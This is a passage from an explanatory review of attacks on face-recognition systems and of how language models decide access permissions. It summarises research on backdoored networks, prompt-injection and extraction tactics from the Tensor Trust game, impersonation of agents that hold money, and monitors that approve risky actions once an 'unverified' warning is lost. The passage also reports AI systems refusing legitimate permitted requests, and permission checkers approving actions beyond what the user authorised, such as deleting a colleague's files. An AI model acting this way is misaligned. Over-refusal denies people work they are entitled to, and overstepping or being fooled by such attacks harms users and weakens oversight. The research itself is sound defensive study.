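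The matching rule made a large difference. A single disguised picture was enough in 38% to 61% of pairs when the system compared a new face with the nearest stored picture, but in only 1% to 4% when it used the average of all stored pictures. This makes geometric sense because a system with a threshold of 0.72 accepts anything within about 44° of the template. Two well-placed additions could therefore bridge the 90° between unrelated people under the nearest-picture rule, whereas adding one picture to ten stored ones barely moves their average.

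In these tests, Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses digitally to photos from a dataset and did not include a liveness check. They assumed that the system stores every face it accepts. They note that Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before updating a template, which an attacker with only a disguise could not supply.

They also built a detector that checks whether successive updates move in the same direction. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second disguised picture, but it also wrongly flagged about 5% to 8% of legitimate updates overall, and 11% to 15% of those in which the user was wearing glasses.

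### Backdoors in the recognition networks

An attacker may also be able to tamper with a network before a company installs it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network learns during training and displays only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern. Companies often use datasets or trained networks from outside suppliers, which gives attackers opportunities to plant one. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in face recognition networks by altering some of the training pictures. Altering 0.05% of the pictures was enough in one network, but 0.01% was not.

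The main attack studied has two stages. First, an insider who is entitled to enrol does so while displaying the trigger. The system can then match anyone who displays the same trigger to the insider. This would let an employee share access to a secure building with any number of outsiders.

Earlier researchers had mostly tested such backdoors in isolated networks. Le Roux and colleagues combined two face detectors, two liveness detectors and five feature extractors into 20 complete pipelines. They ran 15 attack scenarios, each with a backdoor in at most one network. For an attack to succeed, the system must detect the face, classify it as live and match it to another person with the same trigger. They multiplied the rates for these three steps to get an overall success rate. The table gives some results for the pipeline they discuss in most detail.

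| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Face found | Judged live | Matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | Wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness detector | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness detector | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Feature extractor | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
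| Feature extractor | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | Specially designed mask pattern | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The backdoor in the face detector was the most effective, even though this network does not judge identity. It made the detector misplace the eyes and other landmarks, so the alignment step tilted the face. The liveness detector and feature extractor were unaltered, but they handled tilted faces badly, and the extractor gave different people similar templates. A company that inspected only its feature extractor would miss this backdoor. The small patch worked almost perfectly on the extractor it targeted, but the liveness detector rejected about four in five of the faces carrying it. The last row shows that a suitable pattern can sometimes cause false matches without a backdoor.

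Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored network is enough to compromise a whole system. The experiments support this possibility, but the exact percentages are less reliable. In the pipeline shown here, the unaltered liveness detector rejected 96% of genuine faces, which would make the system unusable. A better detector might stop far more of the triggered faces. The researchers acknowledge using simple liveness detectors because they had little access to industry's private datasets and methods.

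The wave pattern was also a digital overlay, which would be hard to reproduce on a real face. In a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note as the trigger and photographed ten people holding it. About 70% of attacks succeeded when both pictures came from the same day, and about 20% when they came from different days. Covering two sides of the note or drawing on it could make the attack fail.

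Because the attack needs an insider, it poses less danger to customers like Ana, who would not enrol with a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to create triggers that would match people who had enrolled normally, but their success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

### Faces rebuilt from stolen templates

An attacker who breaks into a template database finds lists of numbers instead of pictures. In *On the Information in Deep Biometric Templates*, Otroshi Shahreza (2024) showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a face image from such a list, a technique called template inversion. The thesis covers low-resolution, high-resolution and three-dimensional reconstructions. To test whether the reconstructed faces could gain access, Otroshi Shahreza injected them into the system behind the camera and, separately, presented them to the camera.

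Template inversion is possible because a face template, unlike a password hash, reveals when a guess is close. An attacker who can run the face recognition network can compare a reconstruction's template with the stolen one and keep improving the reconstruction. It only has to score above the match threshold, so it doesn't need to be an exact copy of the enrolment photo.

A stolen template can't be used directly against a system with a different recognition network, because separately trained networks represent the same face with different numbers. A rebuilt picture can be shown to any system, and Otroshi Shahreza warns that attackers could use such pictures to impersonate people in systems where those people are enrolled. If the picture looks like Ana, another network should treat it much like any other photo of her, but if it merely contains details that the first network associates with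 her, the second may reject it. Lovisotto and colleagues' glasses often failed in this way when used against another network. A high success rate against the original system is therefore not enough to predict the success rate against others.

If the rebuilt face works elsewhere, a stolen database can do harm for longer than a stolen password, because Ana cannot change her face. This is one reason for template protection, which stores templates in a transformed or encrypted form. An attacker who can write to the database may not need to rebuild a face. TechSpot describes an attack on Windows Hello in which researchers tampered with the stored templates.

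### Access outside the laboratory

The probability that an attacker gets into an account is the probability of obtaining the necessary access multiplied by the success rate once they have it. The experiments estimate only the success rate. Hu and colleagues, for instance, used infrared recordings of willing volunteers and did not show how often a laptop thief could obtain one. Le Roux and colleagues did not estimate how many suppliers of training data are compromised, or how many employees would enrol with a trigger.

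The assumption that the attacker knows the network is also doubtful. Kilany and Mahfouz, in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, consider full knowledge of a model unlikely in practice because designers usually do not disclose its parameters. This secrecy does not protect a company that uses an openly published network if the attacker finds out which one. Knowing the network could raise the success rate of the template poisoning attack from about 15% to above 70%.

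Few reports describe real use of the Windows Hello attacks. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's assessment that the vulnerability behind *Red Bleed* had not been exploited and that future exploitation was less likely. The security company CyberArk had earlier bypassed Windows Hello with a custom USB device that injected false images. Its researchers wrote in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* that they had no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since a successful impersonation may look like an ordinary sign-in in the computer's records.

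## How well language models decide permissions when nobody attacks them

A language-model gate can make mistakes even when every requester is honest. It may approve a request it should have refused (a wrong grant) or refuse one it should have approved (a wrong denial). Researchers have measured both errors in phone permissions, company databases and programming tools. The results depend heavily on what counts as the right answer and on whether the model is given the rule that determines it.

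### Phone permissions

The smartphone gate built by Groschupp and colleagues, of ETH Zurich and Huawei, offers a detailed comparison with people's own choices. In their study, 307 people in the US and UK wrote privacy statements and made 14,682 decisions about whether 14 popular apps could use the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Of the 111 different requests, 84 gave only the app and the permission. The other 27 also described a situation, and the researchers sorted these into three classes:

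- Six were essential, because the user had started something that was impossible without the permission, such as taking a picture without the camera. The expected answer was to allow them.
- Six were sensitive, because they brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the app's purpose or what the user was doing. The expected answer was to deny them.
- Fifteen were discretionary, with no expected answer.

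Six models first decided without seeing any privacy statements. They agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. All six approved every essential request. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six sensitive ones, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models accepted plausible excuses, such as that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. Six sensitive requests are too few to rank the models reliably, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

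A model that usually agrees with the majority may still disagree with a particular person. Mistral's decisions matched one participant's only 27% of the time and another's 91% of the time. To match individuals better, the researchers gave the models each person's privacy statement, but average agreement rose only from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral. Agreement rose by more than 50 percentage points for some participants and fell by as much as 33 for others. It tended to rise most for people who stated strong views and acted on them. The people for whom it fell most included some who wrote permissive statements and then refused most requests, or did the reverse.

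Personalisation made both models more cautious overall. The share of decisions in which the model granted what the participant had refused fell from 16.4% to 10.4% for GPT-4o and from 10.1% to 6.4% for Mistral. On sensitive requests, however, Mistral's share doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. A user who writes that apps can have whatever they want is telling the model to approve requests it would otherwise refuse. Participants approved about 45% of the sensitive requests, perhaps because they trusted well-known apps, so a model that imitated them perfectly would make the same mistakes.

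### Agreement as a measure of correctness

A score based on agreement with participants penalises the model for refusing a needless request that a participant approved. Groschupp and colleagues therefore showed participants some of the personalised GPT-4o's decisions, with its reasons, and asked for their opinion. In the 611 cases where the participant and the model had disagreed about whether to grant access, participants now preferred the model's choice in 49%, rejected it in 42% and were unsure in the rest. They accepted the model's decision in 60% of the cases where it had refused a request they had allowed, but in only 27% of those where it had allowed a request they had denied. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model's reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

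They combined agreement, this feedback and the expected answers to estimate that the model was right 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of request. But the estimate counts the model as right whenever it agreed with the participant. For sensitive requests, the version of the estimate based on expected answers is 93%, although the personalised GPT-4o refused only 86.5% of them. The difference of 7 percentage points comes from requests that the participant and the model both wrongly approved.

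Errors in human labels can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model and human reviewers disagreed on 20 of 688 decisions about which permissions to give AI agents. A second review found that the humans were wrong in ten of these cases and that two were ambiguous. After this review, the model's measured rate of over-granting fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, and its rate of under-granting from 8.1% to 4.4%. Reviewing only the disagreements cannot uncover mistakes that the model and the humans share.

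### Role rules in organisations

Organisations have written rules about who may see what, so an access decision can be judged against those rules rather than anyone's preferences. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such rules when people ask questions about a database. They gave each database four roles, ranging from one with full access to one that could see only a few harmless tables. The model read the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions, then either wrote a database query or refused. Ordinary software worked out the correct decision from the tables and columns the question required.

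The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all small or inexpensive models. They scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of necessary refusals that the model made, and has a maximum of 1. On BIRD, the harder of two collections of databases, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.70 when it decided in one step and 0.85 when one copy wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. Mistral 7B improved from 0.55 to 0.82 with a similar check. Mistral 7B also sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway, so the outcome could depend on which part of the answer the surrounding software read.

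Longer rules caused more errors. GPT-4o-mini's two-step score fell from 0.90 when the permissions averaged 2,700 characters to 0.69 when they averaged 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that wrong grants rose from 5.5% to 33%, but also that the model refused 97% of forbidden queries under the long rules, which would mean it wrongly granted only 3% of them. These figures conflict, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from wrong grants and how much from wrong denials.

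OrgAccess, a test set from 2025, covers permissions across a company. Each item describes an employee's role and permissions along with a request, and the model must choose full access, partial access or rejection. Easy items involve one permission, medium items three and hard items five. Klisura and colleagues note that even GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time, struggled when several rules interacted. In their test, GPT-4o-mini's average F1 fell from 0.29 on easy items to 0.23 on medium and 0.20 on hard ones. It almost never correctly granted full access on the medium and hard items. Adding a checking step raised the three averages to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.25.

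Part of the decline occurs because each additional rule gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If a model applied each rule correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three rules right 73% of the time and all five 59% of the time. The model must also work out how the rules combine, for example when one permits what another restricts.

These results are old, and the models were weak even for 2025. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) ran a similar database test with larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are also about a year old. The table gives errors as a share of all requests. Wrong grants include queries that answered a permitted question but used a forbidden column.

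| Databases | GPT-5: wrong grants | GPT-5: wrong denials | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong grants | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (simplest) | 2.6% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| BIRD | 10.5% | 0.7% | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| LiveSQLBench (most complex) | 17.8% | 4.5% | 13.3% | 8.6% |

On LiveSQLBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused over a third of the questions it should have answered. These wrong denials make up a much smaller share of all requests because the rules permitted only about 24% of them. Wrong grants became more common as questions combined more tables. Some models applied the rules correctly in their written reasoning but then produced a forbidden query. The database's own exact check would normally reject such a query, and Fei and Yang do not propose relying on the model alone.

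### LLMAC and the model as sole judge

In *LLMAC*, Zisad proposes replacing separate systems based on roles, circumstances and the wishes of a file's owner with one trained model. The test case is a homework system with seven rules. For example, authors may replace their homework until they submit it, and nobody may grade homework before it has two reviews. Zisad reports 98.5% accuracy, compared with 14.5%, 58.5% and 27.5% for the three traditional approaches.

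These scores provide no evidence that *LLMAC* learned the conditions about authors, submissions and reviews, though it may have. They are consistent with a test of 200 requests in which the correct answer was "allow" for only 29: 26 uploads, which the rules always permit, and three replacements. A system that approved every upload and refused everything else would get 197 right, or 98.5%. It would also reproduce the other published scores, including the accuracy for each of the seven actions, so *LLMAC* behaved exactly like that crude rule in this test.

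The published examples raise the same doubt. They give the model a user, an action and a file name, but not who wrote the homework or whether anyone has submitted it. In one example, a user asks to grade homework whose file name suggests that it has been reviewed twice, and *LLMAC* refuses because grading requires two reviews. The rule is real, but the explanation does not show that it justifies refusing this request.

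The comparison with traditional methods is weak too. The role-based system scored 14.5%, the same as a system that approved all 200 requests would score. Zisad generated the correct answers by applying the seven rules with ordinary software, so a policy engine could have applied the same rules without error. Having a language model write the rules for such an engine has its own risks. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a simple one-step attempt got wrong 62.5% of the policies meant to deny access.

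### Results from late 2026

Newer models can do much better when the rules are complete. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,594 requests from public examples for two policy engines and tested models on 1,215 of them, using the engines' decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, was right 99.1% of the time. It approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and denied ten of the 767 permitted ones. The wrong approval let a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The choice of model still matters a great deal. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from the same family, approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

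In everyday use, people often don't state the rules. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, products in which an AI agent writes and runs software. Each has a permission checker, a model that decides whether the agent's next action is within what the user asked for, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. The researchers gave the agents 128 ordinary maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files and restarting services.

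The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved this. According to the benchmark, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the user did not mention this limit in the request.

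Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added these missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, both kinds of error fell.

| Product | Wrong grants, original request | Wrong grants, rules added | Wrong denials, original request | Wrong denials, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
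| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Switching to a stronger model without adding the rules did not reduce wrong grants in Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them in Claude Code only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which the product treats as a denial. A model cannot reliably enforce a restriction it has not been given. The benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, so the original error rates probably overstate how often such mistakes occur in normal work.

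Language models still granted some permissions wrongly even when the rules were complete. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. The checker was giving the likely harm more weight than whether the user had given permission.

Models can also refuse requests because the subject seems sensitive. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from spring 2026 or earlier, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated consulting company. Parts of the benchmark imitate attacks, but half of its requests are legitimate. Even when the models had information about the user's permissions and each document's author, they failed on 37% of the legitimate requests. The most common stated reason was that the material, such as personnel data,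 was sensitive, although the user had permission to use it. Some failures occurred because models ran out of turns or stopped after an error, not because they refused.

### Comparison with face recognition errors

A wrong grant resembles a biometric false match, and a wrong denial resembles a false non-match. But language-model gates have no standard equivalent of the biometric threshold, which lets an operator reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

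One possible substitute is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. When Groschupp and colleagues accepted GPT-4o's approvals only at 100% confidence and its refusals at 50% or more, it never granted anything a participant had refused. With these thresholds, GPT-4o decided 64% of requests and left the rest to the user. In 30% of the cases it decided, it refused something the participant had allowed. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the errors on the same decisions, so the model might wrongly grant some new requests.

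The method also depends on the model. GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher when more participants had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such relationship. GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities. An operator who upgrades to a newer model could therefore be unable to use the threshold.

Changing the operator's instructions can have a similar effect to moving a threshold, but the effect is less predictable. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, on voice commands in a car. With general safety guidance, the model carried out none of the 161 commands it should not have carried out, but it also refused all 41 that it should have carried out. With detailed rules, it wrongly carried out six and wrongly refused 17.

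A model can also fail by answering in the wrong format. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured report on each request, it gave no usable decision for 117 to 124 of 160 requests. The software blocked these actions, so the failures could easily be mistaken for correct refusals. When software forced the model to use the right format, every answer was usable, but the model still made both kinds of error.

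Requiring a second model's approval can prevent wrong grants but also cause more wrong denials. Jing and colleagues calculated what would happen if requests approved by Qwen3.5-27B also needed approval from Safeguard, an OpenAI model designed to apply written policies. The second check would have prevented Qwen's only wrong grant and caused 171 more wrong denials.

A language model can also make different decisions about the same request. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A face matcher normally gives the same score whenever it compares the same two images.

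Qwen3.5-27B wrongly granted one request in 448, or about 0.2%. That is more than 20 times the highest false match rate NIST allows, although the two rates measure different things. To be 95% confident that a gate wrongly grants fewer than 1 in 10,000 forbidden requests, testers would need to try about 30,000 of them, randomly chosen, without a single error. The result would apply only to that model, its instructions and requests like those tested.

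## Experiments in persuading a language model to grant access

An attacker can word a request to try to trick a language model into granting access. Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023, recorded hundreds of thousands of such attempts. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built the game as a virtual bank in which a language model, originally GPT-3.5 Turbo, controls access to each player's account.

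### A password checked by a language model

Each player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The game inserts a visitor's input between the two instructions and gives the whole text to the model. The model should reply "access granted" if the visitor typed the code, and refuse otherwise. Attackers see neither the code nor the instructions, and they take part of the player's account balance if they get the model to output "access granted".

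Ordinary software could compare the two strings without error. Toyer and colleagues chose such a simple task so that nobody could dispute whether a reply was correct. Even so, the model sometimes rejected the right code, and players had to enter it again or rephrase it.

Players found two kinds of attack. In hijacking, the attacker gets the model to output "access granted" without the code. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal enough of its instructions to work out the code, and then enters it. Extraction was possible because players often wrote the code into the model's instructions. Some leaks were indirect. One model, whose code was "Croatia", responded with an instruction to name the loser of the 2018 World Cup final.

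The researchers sorted 3,912 successful attack texts by strategy, though the classification was approximate. About 370 asked for the instructions or ordered the model to grant access. About 300 began with long runs of repeated characters, which seemed to make the model treat the owner's opening instruction as unrelated text. Around 110 told the model to play a talking door with a new code that the attacker chose.

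Toyer and colleagues made two benchmarks from 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences, one with 775 hijacking attempts and the other with 569 extraction attempts. They kept a defence only if it accepted the right code on at least two of three reference models, and an attack only if it worked on at least two. The table gives some of the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the reference models, so its low scores partly reflect this selection.

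| Model (2023) | Hijacking attacks resisted | Right codes accepted (hijacking set) | Extraction attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.4% | 89.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% |

The two hijacking columns need to be read together, like a face matcher's two error rates. Llama 2 7B resisted more hijacking attempts than Claude 2.0, but it also rejected four in five people who gave the right code.

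*Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that 6.8% of the benchmark's codes have fewer than five characters, so a scoring program can find them by accident inside ordinary words. This inflates measured extraction by about 18 percentage points for those codes and a little over 1 point overall. At least one of the benchmark's defences is so badly worded that a model following it correctly would grant everyone access.

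Newer models do better on these attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted 86% of them when the defence was in one type of message and 76% when it was in another. After further training, it resisted 94% and 91% respectively. But players wrote these attacks in 2023 for other models. In a separate test, when people adapted their attacks to GPT-5-Mini, it resisted only 63.8% before the further training and 88.2% after it.

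A single message can also defeat many defences. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) found 43 accounts in the game's records that the input "[correct password]" had opened, although they used 36 different codes. If the game had required an exact match, one input could have opened at most eight of these accounts, because each of the other 35 codes belonged to at least one account. Dongol selected only accounts that the input had opened, so they do not show how often it fails.

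### How players copied attacks and repaired defences

Tensor Trust let players read the full text of every attack on their own account so they could improve their defences. Players who read a successful attack could also use it on others. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied both effects in a larger set of 563,349 records. About 416,000 of these were attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded.

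The researchers matched each attack text a player received with up to five others that had circulated among similar players' targets in the previous day but never reached that player. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of the comparison texts. Adjusting for the texts' popularity and wording changed the difference little.

Players reused failed attacks much less often, at a rate of 0.7%. The rate was only 1.0% for near misses, in which the model began with "access granted" but added other words, which the game counted as a failure. Players evidently cared whether an attack had taken money, since they rarely reused near misses even though an independent reader judged that 98% of a sample of such replies granted access at least partly.

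Texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks analysed but 23.2% of the successful hijacks. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Most of the copying came from people who were already attacking others, so the records seem to have helped existing attackers more than they prompted new people to attack.

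Among owners who returned within a week of a breach, 78% deployed a changed defence and 45% used the attack against someone else. After a repair, the success rate of similar attacks against that owner fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. This estimate is based on 203 breaches, and other differences may have contributed because owners chose when to make repairs.

The repairs were often incomplete. The exact text that had caused a breach succeeded in 86% of later attempts before the owner changed the defence and still succeeded in 36% afterwards. The decline is approximate because Chen and colleagues pooled different accounts in the two periods. An owner who rewords a model's instructions cannot be sure that the old attack no longer works, as they could after replacing a stolen password in a system that requires an exact match.

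### A test that the model sets and marks itself

In Tensor Trust, the model had a code to compare with the visitor's text. The models in Abbas and Xu's experiment had no record of the user, who claimed to be a developer, yet Qwen, Mistral and Llama came to accept the claim after first rejecting it.

The user claimed to have been on the team that developed the model and asked whether it could verify this from the conversation alone. When it said it could not, the user asked for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote questions about an undisclosed dataset and non-public training prompts, among other things, although it had no list of correct answers.

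The researchers supplied detailed answers and asked the hosted models to choose between "Verified", "Not Verified" and "Cannot Verify". ChatGPT chose "Cannot Verify". Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral chose "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back and offered to help with its code. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 with a longer and somewhat different script. It gave none of these labels but concluded that the user was its original developer.

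Abbas and Xu write this procedure in symbols. If M is the model, U the user and R the claimed role, then

M(R) → Q,

U(Q) → A,

M(Q, A) → Auth_M(U, R).

The model generates questions Q based on the role R that a user U claims, the user gives answers A, and the model infers from Q and A that the user has that role. Throughout, Auth_ext(U, R) = 0, meaning that no source outside the conversation has confirmed the claim.

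In an ordinary check, the last step would also use an enrolled reference, E. Without E, the model can judge only whether the answers are plausible. Harder questions would not solve this, because the user could get convincing answers from a colleague, a leaked document or another language model.

The accepted identity did not widen the permissions that the researchers tested, even when a model made extravagant claims about itself. Llama, which was running on a Windows computer, said it could see its own cloud infrastructure but still refused to provide server names or secret keys.

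The experiment is small and staged. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model and did not try poor or false answers, so it is unclear how good an answer had to be. The false verdicts had no further effect here, but one like Qwen's could do harm if other software saved it as "role: developer, status: verified" and later relied on that record.

### Impersonating someone to an agent with money to spend

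*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could act on a false claim. Each agent managed a user's simulated accounts for payments, shopping, travel and other purposes. GPT-5.4 played an impersonator who could only send messages. In one type of attack, it first asked for a small amount, such as $50 for parking, and worked up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or disclosed sensitive information.

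On 160 tasks in Chinese, the impersonators' success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The impersonators followed plans that the researchers had developed with fraud specialists, so these rates apply to fairly capable attackers rather than typical scam messages.

Every model verified less than a third of the claims it could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, 31.6%, but attacks on it still succeeded 75% of the time. Checking was not always enough, because in a quarter of the tasks accomplices controlled the contacts an agent might consult, and in another quarter no independent contact was available.

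A safety instruction reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the rate rose to 45.0% when the impersonator added prompt injections. Against Claude Opus 4.6, adding prompt injections instead reduced the success rate from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because they made the messages look more suspicious. A model's ability to resist lies seems to be partly separate from its ability to resist injected instructions.

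*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) extends this kind of test to messages that can include more than text. Attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time when the attacker knew little and the agent could check the story independently. The rate was 19.9% when the attacker knew much more and independent checks were unavailable, and 27.4% when accomplices controlled the checks. An agent may therefore be safer with no checks than with checks that accomplices control. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents refused a manipulative email, but they could check identities only through platforms that an attacker might also have compromised.

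### Unverified claims passed between agents

A false claim can also gain credibility as one model passes it to another. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied chains in which one agent proposes an action, others summarise and store the proposal, and a monitor model approves or refuses the action. Even without an attacker, a summary may keep the statement "this action is authorised" but omit the warning that nobody has verified it.

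Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. Each monitor saw every action in four conditions:

- No claim: the request said nothing about authorisation.
- Marked unverified: a note labelled "unverified" said that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised.
- No status: the note said only that the action was authorised.
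- Marked verified: the same statement had the label "verified".

The effect of losing the warning is

Δ = p(no status) − p(marked unverified),

where p is the approval rate. For the nine openly available models, Hu calculated this rate from the probability each model gave to approving rather than refusing. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the rate is the share of sampled answers that approved.

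| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No status | Marked verified | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% | <1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
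| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% | 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 52 |

Every monitor's approval rates for bare and verified claims of authorisation were within 6 percentage points of each other. Qwen2.5-3B approved only 4% of the actions when nobody claimed authorisation but 99% when somebody did, even when the claim was labelled "unverified", so a small Δ is not necessarily reassuring.

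The "no status" note also didn't mention the planning agent, so part of Δ could come from omitting the claim's source. In another test, on Qwen2.5-14B, the approval rate was 16% when the note included the word "unverified" and 87% when it only attributed the claim to the requester. The explicit warning evidently affected that model's approvals more than the attribution did.

Hu then checked whether ordinary models drop the warning. Summarisers lost the warning's meaning in 10–13% of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for memory lost it in 36–90%. When a real summariser and memory model came before the monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor.

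With the warning intact, those monitors had also refused between 47% and 100% of 16 safe requests. After the notes passed through the chain, the monitors refused none of them. The warning had made the monitors more cautious overall without helping them tell safe requests from risky ones.

A more accurate summariser preserved the wording 98% of the time, but the two monitors tested with it still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries often stated that an action was authorised and mentioned the lack of verification only at the end. An instruction to reject unverified claims removed the effect in two Qwen models but increased it in a third. It also made Llama refuse many legitimate requests.

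Most of these monitors are small models that are several generations old, and a company might give its monitor different instructions. But the effect was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newer models.

### False claims and fake faces compared

To pass a face check as Ana, an impostor needs an image whose template is close to hers, and that image would usually fail on another customer's account. An impostor who writes to a language-model gate may not need to resemble Ana, because the model might accept a plausible story or an instruction that has nothing to do with her. The same persuasive message can therefore work on many accounts. For example, "[correct password]" replaced 36 codes and contained none of them.

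The attacks also require different resources. The infrared attack on Windows Hello needed a modified screen costing up to $400, footage of the victim and access to the victim's laptop. A verbal attacker needs only a way to send text, and can often copy the text from somebody else. When Tensor Trust players reused an attack they had received, they copied it character for character 64% of the time. Persuasion can take effort, since more than nine in ten attacks in the game failed and the impersonators in *SEA* had to keep up a conversation, but failed messages are easy to replace.

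An operator can defend against verbal attacks by changing the model or its instructions, which may make old attacks useless, whereas Ana cannot change her face after somebody has collected pictures of it. The Tensor Trust repairs show that such changes help, but only to a limited extent.

A face matcher also measures how close an impostor came to being accepted. If the threshold is 0.72 and a fake scores 0.70, the operator can record the near miss, limit further attempts or raise the threshold. But attackers who can see the score can use it to improve their fakes.

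There may be no reference to compare a false claim with. The models that accepted Abbas and Xu's claimed developer could assess how expert the answers sounded, but an expert impostor would score as well as a real developer. A monitor's probability of approval has the same weakness, because an unsupported claim can raise it almost as much as a verified one.

A suspicious reply could still warn operators that someone is probing the gate, though it does not show whether that person owns the account. After 58% of the near misses in Chen and colleagues' data, the same attacker hijacked the account within an hour, nearly always with a different text.

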